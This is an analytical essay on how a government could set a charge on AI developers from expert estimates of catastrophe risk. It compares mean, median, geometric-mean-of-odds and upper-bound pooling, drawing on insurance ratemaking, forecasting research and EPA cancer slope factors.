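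*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates what share of its consumption humanity should give up every year, forever, to remove the risk of extinction after AI takes control of the world's main decisions. In one version of the model, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies immediately and a further 1% chance that humanity dies out 50 years later. The share in that version ranges from 12% to 98%, depending on how fast the economy grows and how heavily people discount the future. With 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, it is 25%.

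These results assume logarithmic utility, under which doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are rich or poor. Growiec and Prettner consider this a conservative choice. Most empirical estimates suggest that extra wealth loses its value faster, in which case Growiec and Prettner find that society should give up almost everything to avoid extinction. Two other assumptions raise the estimate. The payment removes the risk completely, which no real safety programme could guarantee, and the 1% risks apply only once AI has taken over, so someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely would pay less today.

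When Growiec and Prettner make both risks ten times as large, the payment rises less than fourfold, from 25% to 94% of consumption. Humanity cannot give up more than all of its consumption, so its willingness to pay levels off as the risk grows. The formula for the charge has no such ceiling, so a tenfold rise in the probability always makes the charge ten times as large.

They also calculated how much risk society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, a parameter that sets how quickly extra wealth loses value. When it is 1, the logarithmic case, society should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction for 30% annual growth. When it is 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. Raising the parameter from 1 to 1.5 therefore lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160, roughly as much as the gap between the concerned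 and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

The 0.28% limit also depends on a questionable starting level of consumption. The numbers in Growiec and Prettner's tables fit a model in which people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. People that far above subsistence already have nearly all the welfare that consumption can bring, so faster growth would add little. If they started at 47 times the minimum instead, the same equations would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 9%, while the 25% payment in the logarithmic case would fall only to about 18%. The results therefore support paying a great deal to avoid extinction much more strongly than they support any particular limit on acceptable risk.

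### Bringing the charge within reach

A government that wants to charge developers for extinction risk without banning their work has to collect less than the full expected harm. How it reduces the charge determines whether the choice of figure still matters.

If the law caps the harm used in the formula at $100 billion, the charges are the same as in the first table, ranging from $0.46 billion to $60 billion depending on the figure used.

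A cap on the charge itself has a different effect, because every figure high enough to reach the cap produces the same charge. Suppose the cap is $5 billion. For a $100 billion loss, a developer would still pay $0.5 billion under the median and $3.95 billion under the mean without the top and bottom estimates, but it would pay $5 billion under either the full mean or an upper bound. For extinction, it would pay $5 billion under every figure in the table, because any probability above 0.00006% brings the charge to the cap.

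The government could also charge a fixed fraction of the expected harm, which would keep the ratios between the figures the same. One ten-thousandth of the expected harm from extinction would be $4 billion under the median and $78 billion under the mean. A developer that persuaded every expert to halve their estimate would save $2 billion under the median and $39 billion under the mean.

The government could instead fix the total that all developers must pay and use the probabilities only to divide it. Suppose it wants $10 billion from two developers. For the first, the nine experts give the answers above, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 9.7%. They agree more closely about the second, with a median of 1% and a mean of 4%. The first developer would pay $3.3 billion if the government divided the bill by medians and $7.1 billion if it divided by means. But if every expert thought the first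 developer exactly twice as dangerous as the second, the first would pay two-thirds of the bill whether the government used the median, the mean or the highest estimate.

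## Why charge on the mean?

The case for the mean rests on a basic rule of probability. Suppose a government gives a 90% chance that an optimistic expert, who puts a developer's risk at 1%, is right. It gives the other 10% to a worried expert who puts the risk at 20%. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

This is the mean of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If a thousand developers were in this position and the worried expert were right about a hundred of them, about 20 of that hundred and 9 of the other nine hundred would cause a catastrophe, or about 29 in total.

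Expected harm is proportional to probability, so at the mean estimate of 2.9%, a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion has an expected harm of $2.9 billion. A charge on the mean makes the developer pay that amount.

Charging on the mean gives a developer reason to take precautions that prevent more expected harm than they cost. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and halves the risk, whichever expert is right, preventing $1.45 billion of expected harm. A developer charged on the mean would adopt it, because doing so would reduce the charge by $1.45 billion. A charge on the weighted median, which is 1% here, would fall by only $0.5 billion, so the developer would reject the measure. A charge on the highest estimate would fall by $10 billion, so the developer would be willing to pay up to that much to prevent the same $1.45 billion of expected harm.

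### When disagreement matters

A panel of experts who all estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe has the same mean as a panel split evenly between 0% and 20%. For a single event that either happens or does not, both panels imply the same probability. A government that cares only about expected harm should therefore charge the same amount in both cases, however much the experts disagree.

This stops being true when the same unknown risk applies repeatedly. The table compares the two panels over ten years, assuming that the yearly risk stays constant and that a catastrophe can happen more than once.

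| | Panel agrees on 10% | Panel split between 0% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in the first year | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number in ten years | 1 | 1 |
| At least one in ten years | 65% | 45% |
| Three or more in ten years | 7% | 16% |
| Catastrophe in year 11, after ten safe years | 10% | 1.9% |

An insurer would expect the same total claims under either panel's estimates, but it would need larger reserves with the split panel, because several catastrophes are more than twice as likely than with the other. For an event that can happen only once, such as extinction, the split panel implies a lower long-run risk.

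A government should also convert each expert's long-run estimate into a yearly rate before averaging. If it averages first, it will charge too little at the start. The split panel's mean probability over ten years is 45%, which is equivalent to a constant risk of 5.7% a year, but its mean probability for the first year is 10%.

The last row of the table shows the effect of learning. Ten safe years are much more likely if the risk is zero than if it is 20%, so the weight on the 20% estimate falls from a half to about a tenth, and the right charge falls with it. If the panel agrees on an estimate and is sure of it, safe years don't change the charge.

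Disagreement also makes testing valuable. Suppose an AI system would bring $12 billion in benefits but might cause a $100 billion catastrophe. At a 10% risk, releasing it is worth $2 billion on average. If a test could show which half of the split panel is right, society could release the system if the risk was zero, gaining $12 billion, and keep it off the market if the risk was 20%. That would be worth $6 billion on average, $4 billion more than releasing it untested, so society should pay up to $4 billion for the test. The developer has the same incentive only if its charge depends on the result. If it must pay $10 billion whatever the result, it has no reason to test.

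### Taxes before and after the harm

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem using an economic model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited group. In the second, it uses what it learned to decide whether to sell or withdraw the system. The harm to other people grows with the number of users, and the developer is usually more optimistic about that harm than society is.

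The model compares a tax equal to the damage that actually occurs with a charge on the mean, which is a tax set beforehand and equal to the damage society expects. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs, a tax on actual damage leads the developer to make the choices that are best for society. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little under that tax, so it releases systems that society would hold back.

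An advance tax solves this for the release decision, because the developer owes the regulator's estimate regardless of what it believes. The developer still underrates the share of the harm that it would suffer itself, but in a country of millions that share is negligible.

Advance taxes do worse at the testing stage. A test exposes its participants to harm, and its benefit is the chance that the system proves safe enough to sell. An optimistic developer overestimates that chance and tests on too many people. Guerreiro and colleagues derive a tax that would correct this too, but the regulator would need to know the developer's true beliefs. The correction is smaller for a pessimistic developer, so developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

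They conclude that a regulator should instead limit the size of the test, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. In their model, this achieves the best outcome even when the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs, which a fixed tax per user generally cannot do. A more complicated tax could match it by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the prescribed numbers of users, but such a tax would effectively be regulation.

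Limited liability strengthens the case for charging in advance. When the tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue, a tax on actual damage fails in both periods, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can pay. An advance tax still produces the right release decision, although the test group remains too large. If the expected damage exceeds the revenue, the tax takes all the revenue and the developer withdraws the system, which is best for society.

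That result depends on the developer's price capturing the whole benefit to users. Customers often gain more than they pay, so a charge above revenue could keep a beneficial system off the market. In the model, the developer can also withdraw a system after the first period with no lasting damage. That is more realistic for fraud or misinformation than for a loss of control over AI.

The model supports an advance charge on expected harm, but it assumes that society starts with a single expectation and does not show how to derive one from the conflicting estimates of experts.

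### How public insurers average rival models

Public insurers do have such methods, because they set premiums from computer models that give different answers. Florida runs a fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. State law requires the fund's premiums to be "adequate, but not excessive", according to the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *26th Annual Participating Insurers Workshop* (2026).

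Paragon Strategic Solutions' *Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund 2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) proposes a formula that averages six models accepted by a state commission. The formula ranks the models by the yearly loss they predict for the fund and gives them weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, so the lowest and highest models each count a sixth as much as a middle one. In 2025, when there were five models, the middle one had half the weight, which brought the result closer to a median.

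Paragon Strategic Solutions also published a loss curve with equal weights but did not use it to set premiums. On that curve, the once-in-a-hundred-years hurricane loss is $75.5 billion, compared with $67.8 billion on the weighted curve. Both amounts are above the range of industry losses that the fund covers, which runs from about $11.9 billion to $30.9 billion. Adding up each curve across that range suggests that equal weights would raise the fund's expected yearly loss by about 15%. Its premiums, projected at $1.35 billion, would rise by roughly $190 million.

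A Florida Senate bill, *SB 1448* (2026), addressed the choice of weights by proposing that the formula average the results of all the accepted models.

A committee of the Texas windstorm insurer recommended a similar compromise for 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025). It would average the estimates of four models, with weights of 20% each for the highest and lowest and 30% each for the other two. The average determines how much money the insurer must have available, not its premiums. The insurer must be able to cover a loss that at most 2% of storm seasons would exceed. It plans for an unusually bad season, but averages across models to estimate how bad that season would be.

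The federal flood insurance programme averages differently. FEMA's *Risk Rating 2.0 Methodology and Data Sources* (2021) describes how actuaries working for FEMA, the US disaster agency, averaged three commercial flood models to set some of the factors in its premiums. They first rescaled the models to give the same total loss, so the averaging mainly changed how the programme divided the bill among properties and had little effect on the total.

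GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the new method matches premiums to the risk of individual properties much better than the old one. Many premiums are still too low. The median was $689 in December 2022 and would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk, according to HSToday's *GAO Asks Congress to Consider a Means Based Flood Assistance Program*. That increase comes from charging for the full risk, not from averaging the models.

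Both programmes add caution separately instead of choosing a higher estimate. FEMA's actuaries followed the professional principle that a rate estimates the expected value of future costs, then added amounts for reinsurance and for the risk that the programme keeps. Florida law adds 25% to build up the fund's cash, which raises premiums from $1.08 billion to $1.35 billion. Policyholders and legislators can so see how much of the premium is expected loss and how much is a safety margin. An AI charge could show its margin in the same way.

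The comparison with AI is weaker because FEMA's actuaries could check their rates against more than 800,000 past claims, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Experts also disagree far more about AI, which makes the weights matter more. If six experts estimate 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%, equal weights give a mean of 10.4% and Florida's weights give 4.8%. The choice of weights therefore changes the charge by a factor of more than two, compared with about 15% for hurricanes.

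### Who deserves how much weight?

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the right weights. Even equal weights make the charge depend on who is on the panel, and if two experts rely on the same study, that study counts twice. Florida's predicted losses likewise depend on which vetted models are included. For 2026 the fund dropped one model and added two, and Paragon Strategic Solutions cites the change as a cause of higher predicted losses.

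However, every charging figure involves a choice of weights. The median of an odd-numbered panel gives all the weight to the middle expert, and the highest estimate gives it all to the most worried one. The mean also limits the effect of a mistake in the weights. In the example that opened this section, doubling the worried expert's weight from 10% to 20% raises the mean from 2.9% to 4.8%, and halving it to 5% lowers the mean to 1.95%, so the charge changes by less than a factor of two. The weighted median stays at 1% in both cases, but jumps to 20% once the worried expert's weight passes a half.

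This reply supports averaging but does not show that the weights should be equal. A government could give more weight to experts who have forecast other events well, but it would have to assume that skill at predicting next year's AI progress carries over to predicting a catastrophe, which may not be true.

A related complaint is that a few high estimates dominate the mean. Even with Florida's weights, the one expert of the six above who says 50% supplies more than half of the weighted mean. The geometric mean of odds would reduce that influence, but it would not equal the weighted probability of the event.

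A defender of the mean can answer that a high estimate should dominate the average. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is 50%, that possibility alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, and a developer charged on a figure below the mean would pay for less than the expected harm. This answer is sound if the 5% is a considered judgment. It is much weaker if the weight comes only from the size of the panel, because being one of six experts on a panel does not give someone a one-in-six chance of being right.

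High estimates therefore deserve the closest checking, but they should be discounted only for flaws in how the expert or model reached them. FEMA's actuaries had such a reason to discount one tsunami model, which predicted extremely high losses at many locations. Its developer agreed that the model's grid was too coarse to be reliable near water. The actuaries then removed the suspect locations, although they identified them partly by the size of the predicted loss. Florida's formula, by contrast, cuts the weight of the model with the highest estimate every year, even if no one has found a flaw in that model.

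### Harms with no finite mean

The mean of a set of probabilities always exists, because no probability can exceed 100%. The size of a loss has no obvious limit, and some distributions of losses have an infinite mean. The economist Martin Weitzman made a related problem famous in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Weitzman assumed that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. He also assumed that they must estimate from limited data how much future consumption could vary. This uncertainty gives the distribution of future consumption a fat tail, in which the probability of very low consumption falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and society should give up almost anything today to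 secure it.

Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. He avoided an infinite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, linked to the value people place on survival, but the answer then depended heavily on that minimum.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considered the second condition implausible, because it implies that society should pay unlimited sums to remove even a tiny chance of extinction. Robert Pindyck added in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra dollar is capped, a thin tail can justify as much spending on prevention as a fat one.

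An AI charge set at the mean loss in dollars can be infinite even without Weitzman's assumption about the value of a dollar. Suppose the smallest catastrophe costs $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a tenth as likely. The mean loss is then infinite unless the law caps the harm. It is $7.9 billion with a cap of $1 trillion, and $16.9 billion with a cap of $8,000 trillion, the value that the previous section put on extinction. If each tenfold increase instead makes the loss about a third as likely, the same change in the cap raises the mean from $62 billion to $5.7 trillion. The legislature's choice of cap could then affect the charge more than the experts' probabilities do.

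Charging on the median probability would not avoid an infinite charge, since even a tiny probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. A government worried about a fat tail has to cap the harm in the formula, whichever probability it uses.

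## Why charge on the median or the geometric mean?

When most experts give low estimates and a few give high ones, the median and the geometric mean of odds both fall far below the mean. The main argument for using the median is that one careless or eccentric expert cannot move it far. Supporters of the geometric mean of odds mainly argue that it has often forecast ordinary events slightly better than the mean of the probabilities.

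For n experts, where p is each expert's estimate and o the matching odds, the formula for the geometric mean of odds is:

o = p / (1 − p)

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

charging figure = O / (1 + O)

Suppose one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The geometric mean of those odds is the square root of their product, 1/891, which is about 1/30, or a probability of 3.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%. For a $100 billion loss, the developer would pay $3.2 billion under the geometric mean and $5.5 billion under the arithmetic mean.

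### Protection against bad answers

A reader replied to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that defends the mean, with an example about a lottery ticket. Nine people say the ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and a tenth, who has misunderstood something, says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make most tickets a bargain, while the median is still one in 100 million.

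Another reader replied with a case in which the same ten numbers should lead to the opposite conclusion. Ten people estimate how likely someone is to catch, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Using the median discards the only informed answer. A government cannot tell from the numbers alone which case it faces, so charging on the median means judging that lone high estimates are usually mistakes.

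The geometric mean of odds protects against high outliers but, as the nine-expert panel showed, not against low ones. If one expert says 10% and another lowers their estimate from 0.1% to one in a trillion, the charge for a $100 billion loss falls from about $1 billion to about $33,000. Seven people in the 2022 forecasting tournament answered exactly zero, and a single such answer would reduce the charge to zero.

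These problems help to explain why forecasting researchers often publish medians. Surveys collect typing errors, misread questions and exact zeros, and a researcher who reports the median doesn't have to decide which of them to delete. It is also harder for people to influence the median by exaggerating. If the panel has an odd number of members, the same person's estimate is the median whether the researcher works with probabilities, odds or yearly rates. A government that used the median would then not have to decide whether to convert estimates to yearly rates before or after combining them.

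### What the median leaves out

The median is a typical respondent's estimate, but a charge has to cover expected harm. The difference is largest when the panel splits into two camps. Suppose 49 of 100 experts put the risk of a $100 billion loss at 60% and the other 51 at 0.1%. The table shows the charge for this panel before and after two experts change sides.

| Charging figure | 49 experts say 60% | 51 experts say 60% |
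|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% ($0.1 billion) | 60% ($60 billion) |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% ($3.5 billion) | 4.0% ($4.0 billion) |
| Mean | 29.5% ($29.5 billion) | 30.6% ($30.6 billion) |

At first, the median would still be 0.1% even if all 49 worried experts, almost half the panel, said 99%. If the government gives every expert equal weight, a safety measure that halves the risk would prevent $14.7 billion of expected harm, but a charge based on the median would fall by only $50 million.

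The second column shows that the median is not always stable either. It holds steady when extreme estimates become more extreme, but it can jump when the number of experts on each side of a gap in the estimates changes. Here, two experts moving across the gap raised the charge 600-fold.

Most real panels include people with estimates in the middle, so such a jump is unlikely. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, with answers spread widely on either side. But the main objection still applies, because even then the median doesn't depend on how high the estimates in the upper half go.

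### Does averaging log odds forecast better?

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää and colleagues, 2014) compared averages of forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. The geometric mean of odds scored better than both the mean and the median.

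A larger sample comes from 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus. With extra weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122 (lower is better). Without the extra weight, the scores were 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy about twice as much as switching from the mean to the geometric mean.

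Newer tests, which combine forecasts by AI models, give less support to averaging log odds. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, paired language models on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events. The simple mean of the two forecasts scored at least as well as both members for 65.7% of 1,121 pairs, compared with 61.5% for the log-odds average.

Peng and colleagues also counted how often a pair matched or beat the strongest model in its group, which each pair left out. The simple mean did so for 6.2% of pairs and the log-odds average for 4.6%. When they fitted the weights on half the questions and tested them on the rest, the rates rose to 28.1% for averages of probabilities and 7.5% for averages of log odds. As on Metaculus, the weights mattered more than the choice of scale.

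*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that averages repeated forecasts of the same question. In that system, averaging log odds, which gives the geometric mean of the odds, does not consistently beat averaging probabilities, and the preference for it on ForecastBench is "empirical, not formal". A practical advantage of log odds is that they limit the damage from a failed run. If four runs say 95% and a fifth fails and counts as 50%, the mean drops by about nine percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by about four. The same should hold at the low end. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 14% and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%.

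### Rare events and wide disagreement

None of these tests appears to isolate rare events on which forecasters' estimates differ a hundredfold, which is the case that matters for a catastrophe charge. An experiment by David Seaver, published in 1978, found little difference between the two averages, but its participants gave probabilities between 5% and 95%, where the averages are usually close together.

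The Brier score is not much help with rare events. If the true probability is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the error adds only 0.00008 to the expected score, about a seventieth of the gap between the scores of the mean and the geometric mean on Metaculus. The same error would make a developer pay ten times what it should. Counting events could separate the two forecasts, but it would take hundreds of comparable questions. Among 300 of them, we would expect three events if the probability were 1% and fewer than one if it were 0.1%.

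Simulations can include wide disagreement, but their results depend on their assumptions. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who follow the same news and stop at different, unknown times. Those who follow it longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives these forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does. It did better in the simulation, and its advantage was larger when the news was more volatile.

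This simulation started at a probability of 50%, so a very low forecast was a sign of knowledge, but for a rare event it may mean that the forecaster has learned nothing. In the essay's example of twenty coin tosses, one expert gives a particular sequence of heads and tails a one-in-a-million chance, which is roughly what anyone would say about a fair coin. Another expert gives the same sequence a 10% chance and must have, or believe they have, remarkable information about the coin. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely by default should likewise treat a high estimate as the more surprising claim and ask for the evidence behind it.

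### Pushing the average towards the extremes

Forecasters who combine many opinions sometimes extremise the result, meaning they move it closer to 0% or 100%. They usually do this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Satopää and colleagues got their best scores this way.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why making a combined forecast more extreme can help. Random error pushes the mean towards 50%, because an estimate near 0% has little room to err downwards and a lot of room to err upwards. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the mean of the log odds. The second distortion affects all three measures. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and hedges to allow for the rest, so the combined forecast is closer to 50% than their combined evidence warrants.

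The right amount of extremising varies between groups. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A power of 1.5 did better on recent questions. The site's forecasters became less underconfident over time, so a correction fitted to their old forecasts may be too strong for new ones.

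A low probability raises a more serious problem, because the correction can go in the wrong direction. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the exact rule for two well-calibrated experts who start from the same probability π and then learn from independent evidence:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

Suppose both experts now put the risk of a catastrophe at 1%. If they started at 50%, each has found strong evidence of safety, and the combined probability is about 0.01%. If they started at 0.1%, each has found evidence of danger, and the combined probability is about 9%. Extremising with a power of 1.5 would give 0.1% in both cases. AI experts have no agreed starting point, so a government has no sound basis for extremising their estimates. Doing so would also lower almost any charge.

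### Updating and adding up

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the government pools the estimates before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose every expert considers a warning sign four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. When the sign appears, each expert's odds should quadruple. If two experts start at 1% and 10%, the geometric mean rises from 3.2% to 11.8% in either order, but the simple mean reaches 18.9% if the government averages first and 17.3% if the experts update first.

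Defenders of the mean reply that the weights should change too. The worried expert gave the warning sign a higher probability, so once it appears, Bayes' rule raises that expert's weight from 50% to about 56%. The weighted mean of the updated estimates is then 18.9%, the same as averaging first and then updating. Keeping the weights fixed, as the geometric mean does to get a consistent answer, means ignoring what the evidence shows about the experts.

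*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the geometric mean also breaks the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. This would affect a government that charges separately for different routes to catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives a 9% chance that the first catastrophe will be a pandemic and 1% that it will be a cyberattack, and another expert gives the reverse. Both put the total risk at 10%. The geometric mean for each route is 3.1%, so a developer charged route by route would pay for a total risk of only 6.1%.

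If a government rescales the figures so that the two routes and "no catastrophe" add up to 100%, the total rises only to 6.4%, still far below the 10% that both experts accept. The result also depends on how finely the government divides the routes. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* notes that the method is defined only for a chosen list of alternatives. The mean gives 5% for each route and 10% for the total however the government divides them.

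Pettigrew and Weisberg call the geometric method "a mixed bag". In one of their examples, two people start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Geometric pooling of their beliefs about the bias gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pooled result has the right balance of heads and tails but counts only half the evidence.

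### Which average fits estimates of AI risk?

Some supporters of the geometric mean would still average probabilities when the estimates come from rival assumptions, only one of which is right. They would average log odds when each expert has already weighed all the assumptions and evidence.

Tammet and colleagues prove the first half of this. They describe a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, its probability is exactly the mean, 55%. Their support for the second half is narrower. Geometric pooling is exact when two experts repeat the same evidence, or when they have independent evidence and both exaggerate its strength in a particular way, for instance by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence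 justifies 4 to 1. Experts giving a considered opinion may not meet either condition.

Surveys on AI risk usually ask for an all-things-considered opinion, which seems to favour the geometric mean of odds. Experts' answers also contain noise. If three experts share information that points to 1% but carelessly report 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the mean of 3.7% is misleading, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are both close to 1%.

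Carelessness seems a poor explanation for the widest gaps, though. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, using the same detailed definition. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, says experts often rely on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence. Their estimates then depend more on their assumptions, and two groups that far apart probably hold rival assumptions. The mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the concerned group is right and the sceptics are wrong, that possibility alone contributes two percentage points, more than the whole geometric mean.

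A government could treat noise in each expert's answers differently from disagreement between experts. It could ask each expert the same question several times, in different formats, and take the median or geometric mean of that expert's answers to reduce the noise. It could then take the arithmetic mean across experts, so that serious disagreement still counts in full.

### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

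In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates argued that people had misjudged AI risk by ignoring uncertainty about its components. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The essay used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six steps, including that aligning advanced AI is hard and that misaligned systems gain enough power to disempower humanity. The model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps.

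Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic. Multiplying the central answers for each step gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the answers. The geometric mean of odds across the simulations was 1.6%, and about half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%.

The low results arise because one low answer can greatly reduce the product, and a high answer cannot make up for it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If one step is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another step to 100% brings it only to 1.3%.

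Taking account of uncertainty about each step lowers the typical result but not the mean. Suppose a model has two independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. Three of the four are below 1%, but their mean is 3.24%, the same as multiplying the two steps' averages of 18%. Critics made the same point about the survey in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*. The mean of the simulations was 9.65%, almost the same as the 9.74% from multiplying the mean answers for the six steps. The drop from nearly 10% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average, not from taking account of uncertainty.

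One critic calculated a minimum for the overall probability from the simulation results, which gave a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk exceeds 35%. If that is right, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%.

Other objections concern the model and the data:

- The central figure depends heavily on a few low answers. When Bates removed outliers, including the lowest 10% of answers, it rose to about 7%.
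- Choosing each step's answer from a different person treats the steps as independent. Respondents who were optimistic about one step tended to be optimistic about others. When Bates multiplied each person's own answers, the geometric mean of odds was about 2.3%.
- A model in which every step must happen tends to produce a low number, even from arbitrary inputs, since six steps at 50% give 1.6%. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe could give a much higher one.

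Grossi (2025) also criticises "linear" models of AI risk in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on another multi-step analysis. Grossi argues that if people have no reason to favour one answer over another, the relationships between the steps make the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and considered the spread of results more important than any average. In the discussion, Bates compared the problem to buying a house that a bad electrician may have wired. If so, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year; otherwise the chance is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the two cases call for different precautions. But the insurer has to set the premium before the owner finds out. If the bad electrician wired one house in five, the average risk is 10.8%, and an insurer that charged every owner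 for the median risk of 1% would soon run out of money.

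## When should a charge rest on an upper bound?

A government that fears charging too little can base the charge on a high estimate instead of an average. It first has to define "upper bound", because the term can mean a statistical confidence limit, a high percentile of expert opinion or the highest estimate anyone gives.

A confidence limit allows for luck in a sample. If 5 of 50 rats develop tumours at some dose, the best estimate of the risk is 10%. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 20%, because a true risk of 20% would produce five tumours or fewer only about one time in twenty. More data bring the limit closer to the estimate. If 50 of 500 rats develop tumours, the best estimate is still 10% but the limit falls to 12.5%.

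A high percentile of expert opinion reflects disagreement among experts, which a larger survey doesn't reduce. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median estimate was 5% and the 95th percentile was 70%. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure the 95th percentile more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to the median.

The highest estimate depends on how many people the government asks, because a new panel member can raise it but never lower it. Suppose one expert in twenty would put a developer's risk at 60% or more. A panel of nine would have a 37% chance of including at least one such expert, and a panel of fifty would have a 92% chance. The charge would tend to rise with the size of the panel, even if nobody learned anything new about AI. If the government counted every published estimate of doom, it would have to use Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

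A percentile avoids that problem, but someone still has to choose which percentile. Suppose the estimates are lognormally distributed with a median of 0.1%, and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of ten of the median. The 90th percentile is then 1.9%, the 95th is 4.4% and the 99th is 21%, so the charge for a $100 billion loss could be $1.9 billion, $4.4 billion or $21 billion. All three percentiles describe the same opinions correctly, so choosing between them is a policy decision about how cautious to be, which no evidence about AI could settle.

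### Chemicals, rockets and bank loans

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a confidence limit to estimate how strongly a chemical causes cancer. Under its 2005 guidelines, scientists usually fit a curve to the tumours observed at fairly high doses and pick a point near the bottom of the observed range. They generally use the lower 95% confidence limit on the dose at that point, which is cautious because a lower dose for the same harm implies a more potent chemical. They then draw a straight line from that limit to zero risk at zero dose, unless they know enough about how the chemical works to justify another method.

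Suppose the curve gives an extra cancer risk of 10% at a daily dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the lower limit on that dose is 2 milligrams. Using the lower limit, the line rises by 5 percentage points per milligram instead of 2, so the estimated risk at low doses is two and a half times as high. For chemicals that people swallow, EPA calls this slope the oral slope factor and defines it as an upper bound "approximating a 95% confidence limit". EPA formerly put the 95% limit on the linear term of the fitted curve, according to its *Comparison Of Cancer Slope Factors For Using Different Statistical Approaches*.

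The 95% applies only to chance in the tumour data, not to doubts about whether people respond like rats or whether the straight line holds at low doses. EPA handles those doubts with default assumptions that protect health, which it describes as agency policy. It accepts that the resulting estimates are "more likely to overstate than understate" the danger. The guidelines also call for central estimates where practicable and suggest emphasising them when ranking chemicals.

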